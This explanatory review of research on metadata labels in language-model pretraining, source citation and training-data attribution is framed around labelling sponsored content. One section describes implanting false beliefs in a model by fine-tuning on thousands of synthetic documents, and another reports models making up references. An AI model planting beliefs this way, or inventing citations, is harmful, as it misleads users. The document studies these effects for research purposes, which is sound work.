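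If that is right, a sponsor label might separate paid text from other text without teaching the model to distrust the paid text. Suppose every Norvane article begins "Paid for by Norvane". The label would help the model predict the articles' friendly tone, mentions of heating bills and praise for heat pumps. Training rewards the model for predicting the praise whether or not it is deserved, so an arbitrary string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" would help just as much as the sponsor's name.

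A model would have to learn from other documents to distrust paid claims. Many web pages explain that advertisements exaggerate, and a model might connect this to the words "paid for by", but it couldn't connect it to a random string. The wording of a label could therefore affect distrust even though it made no difference to average scores. The ten tests can't show whether it does, because none of them requires a model to choose between a paid claim and an independent one.

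The results with random strings don't rule out that models learn which sources are good. A model could learn from the pages that documents labelled with one string are full of useful facts and those labelled with another are mostly gossip. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for MeCo's benefit. The model may give priority to useful sources, as if it were choosing its own mixture of training data, or the labels may help it organize what it learns without any judgement of quality. Experiments with tags for reliable and unreliable text test more directly whether models learn which sources are good.

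The experiment also lacks a control in which every document gets a different random string. Such strings would not group the documents, so if they had helped as much, the grouping explanation would be wrong. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Beyond URLs*, putting the same five meaningless new tokens in front of their training documents. The average score on nine tests rose from 46.7 to 47.1, compared with 47.7 for full addresses. Part of the benefit may therefore not depend on information about the source.

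But the model apparently used these tokens to sort texts by quality from their wording alone. The researchers examined how strongly the trained model drew on each token and found different patterns for well-written and poorly written documents. An existing fixed string, the "https://" at the start of every address, gave no benefit.

### Why the studies disagree about topic labels

Gao and colleagues found that topic labels helped almost as much as addresses, but Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that only addresses sped up training. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's educational pages. With full addresses, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final test scores. Labels for topic and format did not speed up training, and neither did scores for educational quality.

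Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the labels. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each document, such as "gaming forum", without a fixed list. This took about as much computing as training the model itself. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used the ready-made categories of Wettig and colleagues, whose 24 topics and 24 formats allow only 576 combinations. A label like "health, knowledge article" applies to a huge number of pages that have little else in common.

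*Beyond URLs* tested this explanation by making both kinds of label more detailed. The table gives average scores across nine tests. The ordinary model averaged 46.7.

| Label | Coarse version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Educational quality | 46.6 (scores of 3, 4 or 5) | 47.3 (scores from 25 to 50) |
| Topic and format | 46.7 (576 combinations) | 47.3 (no fixed list) |

Both detailed versions helped, which reconciles the studies on topics. But 26 quality scores helped and 576 combinations of topic and format did not, so the effect must depend on what a label describes as well as on the number of possible labels.

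Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried MeCo itself, with a cooldown, and got an average of 46.7, the same as the ordinary model. They suggest that the different training text, model and testing software may explain why MeCo didn't help. Addresses helped only in their own version, which left a random 10% of documents without a label throughout training. They also found that adding the coarse quality score to the full address lowered the average from 47.8 to 46.1.

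A sponsor label can also be coarse or detailed. On this evidence, a label with only two values, "paid" and "not paid", would probably not speed up training. The payer's name is more detailed and might speed it up. But a developer who wants faster training can use the address, which is free, so the reason to collect sponsor labels has to be their effect on the model's answers. Coarse labels may still be useful for that, since Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that their coarse topic labels steered the model well.

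*Beyond URLs* also tested whether small classifiers could identify an article's author from a model's internal activity, using 2,157 *Guardian* articles by 13 journalists. The classifiers worked better on models trained with full addresses or detailed topics than on the ordinary model, although no label named an author. Training with addresses seems to make a model more sensitive to writing style. That might help it recognize an agency's copywriter behind Dana Reyes's byline, but telling apart 13 journalists writing under their own names is much easier than detecting a ghostwriter imitating someone else.

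### When the prompt is too short to reveal the source

Training with labels can also make a model worse at handling text without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues showed this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), using artificial languages in which they knew the exact origin of every sentence.

A program built each sentence in five rounds, starting from a single symbol. In each round, it replaced every symbol with two or three new ones, following one of two sets of rules. Five choices between two sets give 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. A full label recorded all five choices, and a partial label recorded only the first choice or the first three. Half of the training sentences had the label, and half had blanks in its place.

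The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence, without a label, and counted how often it completed the sentence correctly.

| Choices in the label | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

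With a five-token prompt, the model trained with full labels never produced a correct sentence. With longer prompts, it did about as well as the model trained without labels. Models trained with partial labels did somewhat better than both.

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the task in two. A model that has no label has to guess the source from the prompt and then continue the text as that source would:

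p(continuation | prompt) = Σ p(source | prompt) × p(continuation | prompt, source)

Training with labels makes the model better at predicting text once it knows the source, but gives it less practice at guessing the source from the prompt. Labels therefore help with long prompts, which make the source easy to guess, but short prompts leave the model with a poor guess. Classifiers trained to identify the source from the models' internal activity confirmed this. On short prompts, they did little better than chance for models trained with three or five choices in the label. The gap with models trained without labels mostly closed at 50 to 100 tokens.

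All the models had the same average error in predicting the next token when the prompt had no label, so a developer who monitors only that average would miss the problem.

Results on real text are similar but much milder. In Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's study, full addresses raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt contained five solved examples, but only to 46.9 when it contained none. Short prompts thus left almost no benefit, but performance did not collapse. The origin of real text is also easier to identify from a few words than that of the artificial text, because slang or legal language narrows it down a great deal.

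The finding still matters for sponsor labels because many people ask short questions. "Should I get a heat pump?" could come before a sales pitch or an engineer's advice, and a model that has relied on labels may be worse at predicting which is more likely. If the developer puts a fixed label such as "independent" in front of each question, the model doesn't have to infer the kind of source from the question alone. An undisclosed advertorial is a smaller problem because it usually runs to hundreds of words, which gives the model enough text to recognize it.

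### Labels in training and labels in the prompt

Later work has applied metadata conditioning to other labels and much larger models. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested it on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They trained models on English-language news, with or without each article's web address, country and continent in front of it. Then they asked each of 1,700 questions twice, with a different country in the prompt each time, and counted how often the model's preferences moved towards the right answer both times.

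| Model size | Labels in the prompt only | Labels in training and in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels helped, slightly more in the larger model. But most of the effect came from naming the country in the prompt, which worked fairly well even for a model trained without labels. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model only once, so the extra 1.7 and 2.8 points could be partly luck, and they tested no model above 3 billion parameters.

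This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing labels in training with source information shown only at answer time. It gives some support to the second, cheaper option. But the comparison with sponsors is loose. Every model has learned a good deal about Japan from ordinary text, but it may have learned nothing about who paid for which article on heating. The model also can't learn from a label in the prompt which claims from its training came from Norvane.

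Mukherjee and colleagues also removed the labels one at a time and found that the address alone supplied most of the benefit. Country and continent labels added little, probably because many addresses already contain a country code or the name of a local newspaper. Models trained without articles from a continent predicted that continent's news worse, with or without labels, so a dataset builder who deletes a sponsor's articles can't expect a label to restore what was in them.

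The largest known example is *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model with 196 billion parameters from the Chinese company StepFun. StepFun put a line with the content type, language, domain and source in front of each training document. For the first 3.8 trillion of about 17 trillion tokens, it trained the model to predict this label as well as the text that followed it, although Gao and colleagues had found that training on the label was slightly harmful. StepFun then stopped training the model to predict the labels, assuming it had learned to use them. Step 3.5 Flash shows that labelling is practical at commercial scale, but it doesn't show how much labelling helps, because StepFun doesn't compare it with a model trained without labels.

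None of these projects used a field for the sponsor or funder, and no published training run seems to have done so. A few used labels that could indicate paid content, though those labels weren't meant to record who paid. Some of the full web addresses in Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's experiments may have had "sponsored" as a folder name, and Gao and colleagues gave "restaurant advertisement" as an example in their instructions for writing topic labels.

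A university could afford a first experiment. Each of Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter models took about two days to train on 32 processors. Three such models would be enough to test resistance to influence: one trained without the sponsored articles, one with them unlabelled, and one with them labelled. A fourth, with a random string in place of each sponsor's name, would show whether the model responds to the fact of payment or only to the way the labels group the articles.

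## Training a model to name its source document

MeCo puts a web address in front of each document, which trains a model to predict the text from its source. To name the source of a claim, a model has to predict the source from the text, which MeCo doesn't train it to do.

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test of whether keeping identifiers in pretraining lets a model cite what it learned. An earlier model, Galactica, had learned to predict the references in scientific papers. Khalifa and colleagues wanted a model that could cite any document it had trained on from memory.

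### Identifiers first, questions second

The dataset contains 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document mixes facts about two to four people, such as where they studied or worked, and each fact appears in only one document. Each document's identifier joins the first three letters of each person's surname, with the people in random order. For example, a document about people named Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston has the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

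In the first stage, the researchers continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents with the identifiers in the text. The second stage was instruction tuning. Each example had a question, its answer and the identifier of the document that supports it. In one example, the question is where Lora Johnston works, the answer is "Microsoft Teams" and the identifier is the one above. This stage teaches the model to cite, but the model is supposed to have learned the link between a fact and its identifier in the first stage.

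The tuning examples covered only half of the documents. Khalifa and colleagues then asked 20,000 questions about the other half, whose identifiers the model had seen only in pretraining. For a document in the tuning half, the model may have practised other questions with the same identifier as the answer. The questions about the other half are the more important test because nobody could write practice questions for every page of a web crawl, so a model would have to cite most of its sources from pretraining alone.

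With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of these questions correctly. When its answer was right, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time. The surname in a question is a clue to the identifier, but it can't explain most of this result. The model still named the right document 39.8% of the time with random eight-digit identifiers, which contain no such clue.

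Models cited their sources poorly when the identifier appeared only once in each training document, before or after the text. Khalifa and colleagues think this is because the model links the identifier to the whole document, while a question supplies only one fact from it. Putting the identifier at the end worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document between its answer and the citation, but this makes every answer longer.

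The model also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Copying facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. One likely reason shuffling helps is that it puts different facts in the first sentence, where the model has to work out the identifier. After that sentence, the model can copy the identifier from a few words earlier.

Repeating the identifier lengthened the training text by about 80%. Every version of the model got worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, even the one trained without identifiers, because the artificial biographies don't resemble real writing. The version trained with repeated identifiers did worst. Repetition didn't reduce the model's accuracy at answering questions, which was 80.9% without identifiers.

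### Citing real documents from memory

The method did much worse on real text. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, Common Crawl pages, scientific papers and fictional articles that the model could not have seen before. The identifiers were the documents' titles, and a language model wrote new titles for pages where the original was missing or poor.

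In a method called Active Indexing, language models wrote questions and answers about the documents to strengthen the link between facts and titles. Some questions named a document and asked what it contained about a person or an idea. Others required several documents to answer, and those answers cited a title for each claim. The method added about seven times as much text as the original collection.

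The table gives the percentage of citations that were correct. All rows except the last are for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Scientific papers | Fictional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title at the end of each passage | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
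| Active Indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, with three examples in the prompt | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about the scientific papers, but none of its citations were right. The comparison is partly unfair, because the program restricted the other models to titles in the collection. Still, a model can clearly give a correct answer without being able to name the document it came from. Wikipedia articles are easier to cite because their titles are usually the names of their subjects.

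More repetition didn't solve the problem. In a test with only the fictional articles, when the model was given a document's full text, extra passes over the training text raised the share of titles it could name from 27.0% to 74.6%. When it was given only a question and its own answer, the share fell from 7.8% to 6.0%, compared with 54.2% under Active Indexing.

The identifiers did little harm to general knowledge in this smaller test. Accuracy on a trivia test fell from 56.0% to 50.8% after training on the fictional articles without titles, and to 50.5% with Active Indexing. Most of the loss therefore came from training on a narrow collection.

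Even with Active Indexing, about 70% of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations were wrong. The true figure is probably a little lower, since some citations counted as wrong supported the answer but weren't the expected document. A 14-billion-parameter version did better, with 31% to 41% correct. Wrong citations can look convincing. When Huang and colleagues asked how Boston was addressing its digital divide, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which sounds relevant but doesn't support the answer.

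Searching at answer time is still better if the search works well. On the fictional articles, a model with a good search program answered 62.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.9% for one relying on memory. When most of the search results came from a weaker program, the searching model's score fell to 19.8%. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest combining search with memory.

### Invented references

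Models without this training often make up references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for scholarly references without web search and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are slightly too high, since a web search found that 8 of 75 references counted as made up were real. *GhostCite* (2026) reports invalid citation rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models. Most of Naser's models were small and cheap, and today's best models may do better.

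Web search reduces fabricated citations but doesn't eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with real search results still fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited.

Khalifa's and Huang's teams prevented invented references by allowing only identifiers from the training collection. Their models therefore had to name a real document even when none fitted. Neither team's main test included questions where the right reply was "I have no source", so those tests don't show how often the models would have cited a document that wasn't the source.

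### Matching an answer to the training text

A developer can also search the training data after the model answers, without changing the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes in full. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

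This is possible because the tool has an index of the training text, sorted alphabetically from every starting position, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest passages that the answer shares word for word with the data and keeps those with the least common wording, about 23 for a typical answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, then ranks them by relevance. Users can usually open a pretraining document's original web address.

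A match proves that the words were in the training data, which a model's own citation can't do. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove that the document caused or supports the answer. The tool also joins overlapping passages, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full in any one document, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out. Matches can also fall mostly outside the model's decision. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to an OLMo model's moral judgements, only about 1% of the matching tokens were in the decision, and 86% were in the reasoning before it.

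Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first when variables in the code had been renamed. Searching by meaning can find reworded text, but it also makes errors. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on fictional encyclopedia articles and added near-copies that lacked the key facts. The best standard search method found the right source in its top ten results 37.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for a program trained for the task.

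### Which documents caused the answer

To prove cause, an experimenter would have to train the model again without the document:

effect = p(answer, trained with the document) − p(answer, trained without it)

This takes far too much computation to do for every document. Influence functions instead estimate a document's effect on an answer by comparing the change that training on the document would make to the model's parameters with the change that would make the answer more likely. The more the two changes agree, the higher the document's score.

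Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such estimates by retraining small models. They removed sentences from a Wikipedia collection if they mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the collection fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. For each fact that the model learned only when those sentences were included, they examined the ten sentences that one leading method ranked as most influential. Just 19% of these mentioned both halves. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in these estimates could lead to "unwarranted blame".

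*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), a larger study, traced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers back to documents in C4. It also found that the documents that influence an answer are not always the ones that state the fact, though the two overlapped more in better models.

Sponsored text is also harder to trace when it is repeated. If forty sites carry the same Norvane article, removing any one copy may change almost nothing, even if the forty together changed the model's answer, so an experimenter would have to remove them all at once. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that estimates also get worse when many documents state the same fact in different words. One method found about 90% of the supporting documents when each fact had only one, but under 10% when each fact had fifty.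 Scoring only the most relevant words in each document and using a different measure of error improved results by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods, so part of the problem may be fixable.

### From a herbicide study to its payer

Suppose a farmer asks a model whether Talbrex, a fictional herbicide, is safe to spray. The model answers that "field studies found no lasting harm to workers" and names a review by three university toxicologists. Even if the review exists and contains the claim, its title doesn't show who funded the review.

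To name the payer, the model needs a funding record linked to that document. The review's acknowledgements might name the manufacturer, but evidence of ghostwriting may be in separate court papers, as it was for the glyphosate review. Naming the payer also requires determining whether the model learned the claim from the review or from an independent article that repeated it. A text match may not identify the source. If the sentence is on 400 pages and OLMoTrace picks ten at random, the original has a 2.5% chance of being among them.

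Wrong citations would also produce false accusations. Suppose 33% of the model's citations are correct, about the rate for scientific papers with Active Indexing, and 40% of cited documents have funding records, whether or not the citation is correct. In 100 answers, the model would name a funder 40 times, but only about 13 of those names would come from the right document. In most of the other 27 answers, it could blame a company that had nothing to do with the claim.

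A developer could instead train the model to name the payer. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to add a tag after each answer for the dataset it came from. The models chose the right tag out of five about 96% of the time. This is weak evidence that they remembered their sources, because the datasets covered such different subjects that a small separate classifier did slightly better. But the method also worked with 199 tags for fictitious authors. Mo and colleagues added the tags after pretraining, and say using millions of tags remains an open question.

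A payer tag might be easier for a model to learn than document identifiers, because all twelve of Norvane's articles would share it. But document identifiers make funding errors easier to correct, because an editor can update the separate funding record without retraining the model.

### The privacy of authors

Unlike sponsor labels, which usually name companies, author labels usually name people. A model trained on author labels could list what a private person has written across dozens of sites. It might also learn to recognize her style and link her anonymous posts about an illness to her signed letters in a newspaper. Huang and colleagues warn that citing from memory may lead a model to reveal more private text, but leave measuring the risk to future work. OLMoTrace can also make personal information in the training data easier to find.

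The simplest reply is to label only institutions. The label "Written by the manufacturer's staff" gives a reader most of what matters about the Talbrex review without naming an employee. Labeling only institutions would miss cases in which the money went to individuals, such as the columnists Jack Abramoff paid, and naming a one-person company would still identify a person.

Huang and colleagues suggest replacing names with codes. If a code is calculated from the name alone, anyone with a list of names can calculate the codes and find the match, so random codes with a private key list would be safer. But models learn meaningless identifiers less well. In a trial by Huang and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter model picked the right title for 53.3% of documents, but the right number for only 2.0%.

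Another of their suggestions, differential privacy, limits how much any single document can change the model. This conflicts with the purpose of source-aware training, since a model can't cite a document that has barely changed it. Mo and colleagues' models report a tag only when the developer adds a special key to the prompt. This hides the tags from ordinary users, including those who want to know the source, but the model still contains the link to it.

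Khalifa and colleagues propose training a model to cite only selected sources, such as Wikipedia, to save money. Developers could use a similar rule to protect privacy, labelling journals, newspapers and company websites but not forums or personal blogs. Paid posts on those blogs would remain unlabelled.

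## Whether models learn to discount text marked unreliable

A sponsor label protects a model from influence only if training on a labelled article changes the model's answers less than training on the same article without the label.

Two experiments trained models on text marked as unreliable, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, models learned to rely less on statements that began with a particular meaningless string. In the second, models trained on documents with a plain warning that they were false still came to treat all but the most implausible claims as true.

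### Two meaningless tags

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a small dataset). Their dataset covered 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random aliases. Some documents were "definitions" that linked an alias to a name, and others were questions and answers about the person behind the alias. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings.

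In the first stage, one of two tags ("kemvot" and "sifrab" in this example) always marked true definitions, and the other always marked false ones. No document explained the tags, so the model could learn what they meant only by comparing the definitions with the answers to the questions. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with the same tags but no questions.

| Stage | Definition | Question and answer in a separate document |
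|---|---|---|
| 1 | kemvot xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| 1 | sifrab abc Socrates | Where did abc live? The UK |
| 2 | kemvot bgn Darwin | None |
| 2 | sifrab qwe Curie | None |

Socrates never lived in the UK, so the "sifrab" definition does not help answer questions about abc. After the second stage, the researchers asked what bgn and qwe did. The model's answers fitted the new definitions more often when those definitions had the reliable tag, whereas a model that ignored the tags would be about equally likely to call bgn and qwe scientists. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

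The researchers describe the differences as "small but significant", based on 20 runs with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the gap came from relying on one kind more when answering, not from memorizing it better.

Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, but was unclear in T5-3B, which has a different design. A tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak version, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier training on web text.

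One result complicates the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable tag. The researchers gave some second-stage definitions a third tag, which the model had never seen. When asked for names, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages. A model may believe new text by default, and the first stage may mainly have taught it to doubt one tag. If sponsor labels worked the same way, labelled articles would lose influence, but undisclosed advertorials would not.

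When the tag came at the end of the definition, the effect disappeared for questions about names and was weaker for other questions. This supports the earlier point that a disclosure at the bottom of an article is weaker than one at the top.

### Why a tag might change what a model learns

Each training step on a definition also changes the model's answers to questions about the alias, which is the kind of effect that influence functions estimate. If d is the gradient for the definition (the direction in which its error rises fastest), q is the gradient for the question and η is the step size, then for a small step

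change in the question's error ≈ −η × (d · q)

The product d · q is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. If η is 0.01, a product of 20 reduces the error by 0.2, and a product of 2 reduces it by 0.02. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage aligns the two gradients more closely for definitions with the reliable tag, so the model learns more about the question from the same definition.

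They found some support for this explanation. Before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the gradients for definitions and their matching questions were already better aligned under the reliable tag. The effect also weakened when each training update averaged over more documents, as the explanation predicts, but that test isn't decisive because all of the model's scores fell.

Alternatively, the model may store both kinds of definition and learn to retrieve only the reliable ones. If it did this by checking a stored tag, its internal activity while answering should show which tag the definition had. A simple classifier couldn't identify the tag from this activity when the tag came first, even though that order produced a clear effect.

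The model may also have learned that one tag means "is" and the other "isn't". In a summary on the project's website, the researchers object that this wouldn't explain why the tags change what the model learns from new text. They also skipped the first stage and used the plain words "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when the question asked for a name, but not when it asked about something like the person's country. A plain denial therefore had some effect even without evidence that it was accurate, but the effect didn't extend to facts that followed from the statement.

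### Documents with a warning at the top

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how to implant false beliefs in a model, which they think could be useful for AI safety. For each false claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook passages of about 500 tokens each. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

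The claims varied in plausibility. One was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. A less plausible one was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and one of the most implausible was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers counted a claim as deeply believed if the model used it in related tasks, defended it when challenged and represented it internally much as it represents true statements. When the text carried no warnings, the method often produced such beliefs, though those in the most implausible claims were fragile.

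They then repeated the training with several kinds of warning.

| What the researchers added | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| One sentence stating that the document is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Weaker only for the most implausible claims |
| A statement that this is a fake document from "Makebelievistan" | Weaker only for the most implausible claims |
| The one-sentence warning plus an account of which parts are false | Weaker only for the most implausible claims |
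| A warning in a training conversation, before the user's question or the reply | Weaker only for the most implausible claims |
| An instruction to pretend the claim is true, above a document | None for the most implausible claims, and weaker on one test for the others |
| An instruction to pretend the claim is true, at the start of a training conversation | No belief in any of the claims |

For the more plausible claims, the first four warnings had little or no effect. The instruction to pretend worked much better, and in conversations it worked completely. It listed the false facts, stated that they were false and told the model to act as if they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the model gave true answers again.

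Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction puts the model into a role, and that training then changes how it plays the role but not what it says in its own voice. The format also mattered, since placing the same kind of instruction above an ordinary document only partly kept the model from believing the document.

### Recognizing a warning and learning from it

When Slocum and colleagues asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily pointed out the warning and identified the documents as false.

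If a user asks a model whether a document is reliable, a warning in the document determines the right answer. In training, however, the model only has to predict the next token. If a document says that cakes bake at 450°F, "450" is the right prediction whether or not there is a warning at the top. The model could learn to make that prediction only after a warning, but little in the training data penalizes it for making the same prediction elsewhere, because most of the ordinary web pages in the mix have nothing to do with cakes.

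Models also have trouble applying a warning in a prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* found that two models in its 2026 tests still shifted their answers towards those of a predictor described as always wrong. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes misjudging a source from failing to act on a correct judgement.

Two other results from Slocum and colleagues suggest that general knowledge about dubious text doesn't help models much either. Llama rated most of the false documents as highly artificial before it was trained on them, even without a warning, but the training still changed its beliefs. The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the technique, and the technique still worked as well on that model as before.

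This weakens the earlier suggestion that a model could learn from pages about advertising to distrust the words "paid for by". The test was slightly different, though, because the false documents had no warning connecting them with the blog post.

Slocum and colleagues varied the apparent authority of the sources by rewriting the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or missing. Training on each version produced the same degree of belief in the claims.

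### What could reconcile the results

The two experiments differ in whether the training data gave the model a reason to doubt the marked text. In the first, believing a definition with the unreliable tag led to wrong predictions about the answers. In the second, the document carried a warning that it was false, but no other training document showed that claims with such warnings tended to be wrong. Models may therefore learn to discount marked text only when other training data shows that the mark predicts errors.

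Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested part of this idea by making their tags less accurate. The gap between the tags' effects shrank as accuracy fell, and the model ignored tags that were right only half the time.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found the same pattern with invented newspapers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two contradictory biographies of each of a set of made-up people. Each biography began with "According to" and the name of a newspaper from one of two groups. For some of the people, the researchers added biographies without a source, and varied how often these supported each group's version. They then tested the model on the remaining people, for whom it had only the two conflicting versions. When the added biographies had supported both groups equally, the model showed no clear preference. The more they had supported one group, the more often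 the model favoured that group's version.

The same method could undo a preference from pretraining. As *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out, models trained on unlabelled text have to tell sources apart mainly by style. Li, Cao and colleagues' model preferred a newspaper-style version to a novel-style one in 63.9% of comparisons before they added any supporting biographies. Equal support for both styles removed the preference, and nine-to-one support for the novel style reversed it. An advertorial written like a news article probably benefits from the preference for newspaper style.

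These experiments show that a mark can gain influence by predicting which claims the rest of the data supports, but they don't show that Slocum and colleagues' warning failed because it didn't predict this. To test that explanation, a researcher could train one model on thousands of documents in which the warning appears above claims that other documents contradict, and a second model on documents in which it appears equally often above true and false claims. Both models would then be trained on new claims with the same warning. If only the first model doubted the new claims, the explanation would be right.

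There is also a good argument against this: Llama had already trained on a huge amount of text in which words like "false" and "fake" accompany false claims, so the warning's wording should have predicted error from the start. One possible answer is that most pages that call a claim false then refute it, and few follow the warning with 500 tokens of sincere support. Conversations that begin with an instruction to pretend may be more familiar to the model, since companies train chatbots to play roles on request and later stop. This could explain why the instruction worked in conversations, but it is speculation.

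The amount of text may also explain part of the conflict. Without warnings, Slocum and colleagues' models usually began to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the main experiments used 40,000. If a warning removed 80% of a document's effect, 40,000 documents with warnings would have the effect of 8,000 without them, which could still be enough. A discount should be easiest to see for the most implausible claims, because they needed more documents, and the warnings did work for those claims. But on one of the harder tests, belief in the other claims also kept growing with more documents, so a discount as large as 80% should have been visible there too, and it wasn't.

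The results may also conflict less than they seem to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a small difference between two tags, and their model still learned some of the text tagged unreliable. Slocum and colleagues looked for a large drop in belief and might not have noticed a small one.

Neither experiment reproduces pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model went through the first-stage data 20 times, with five training questions for each alias. In pretraining, a sponsored claim might appear only once, with no independent check of it anywhere in the data.

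### How informative a sponsor label must be

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a label has to predict errors before a model discounts the text it marks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, documents without a source repeated one of the two descriptions, showing which outlet was right. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

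The information column in the table measures how much the outlet's name reduces uncertainty about whether a description is right, where one bit settles an even yes-or-no question. It comes from the formula

information = H(overall share right) − average H(share right for each source)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| TechNews right | BusinessNews right | Information in the name | Answers that matched TechNews |
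|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 bit | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 0.19 bits | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 60% |

The last figure is fairly close to the 50% expected by chance. A source's name can therefore have a strong effect even when it is an imperfect guide. But the model had to choose between two conflicting descriptions, and in the first three rows one outlet was wrong most of the time.

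Sponsored text is rarely that unreliable. Nobody knows how often sponsored claims are false across the web, but suppose that 94% of claims in sponsored articles are true, compared with 96% in independent ones, and that there are equal numbers of sponsored and independent claims. The label then provides about 0.0015 bits per claim, less than a hundredth of the information in the 75% row. A model would need far more examples to learn the difference, and it should learn to trust sponsored claims only slightly less.

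A label is more informative about the claims a sponsor cares about most. In the earlier calculation about product reviews, praise was worth 0.51 from a sponsored writer and 0.80 from an independent one. By the same formula, the label provides about 0.06 bits per article praising a product, roughly 40 times as much as for an average claim. A model should therefore discount Norvane's praise for its own heat pumps but largely believe what it says about the length of the warranty. These experiments can't show whether models would learn that distinction, because none of them made a source reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others.

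A model that learned to discount sponsors' statements too strongly might reject a true statement from Norvane despite independent evidence for it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions tagged reliable more than true definitions tagged unreliable, even though the training questions and answers contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

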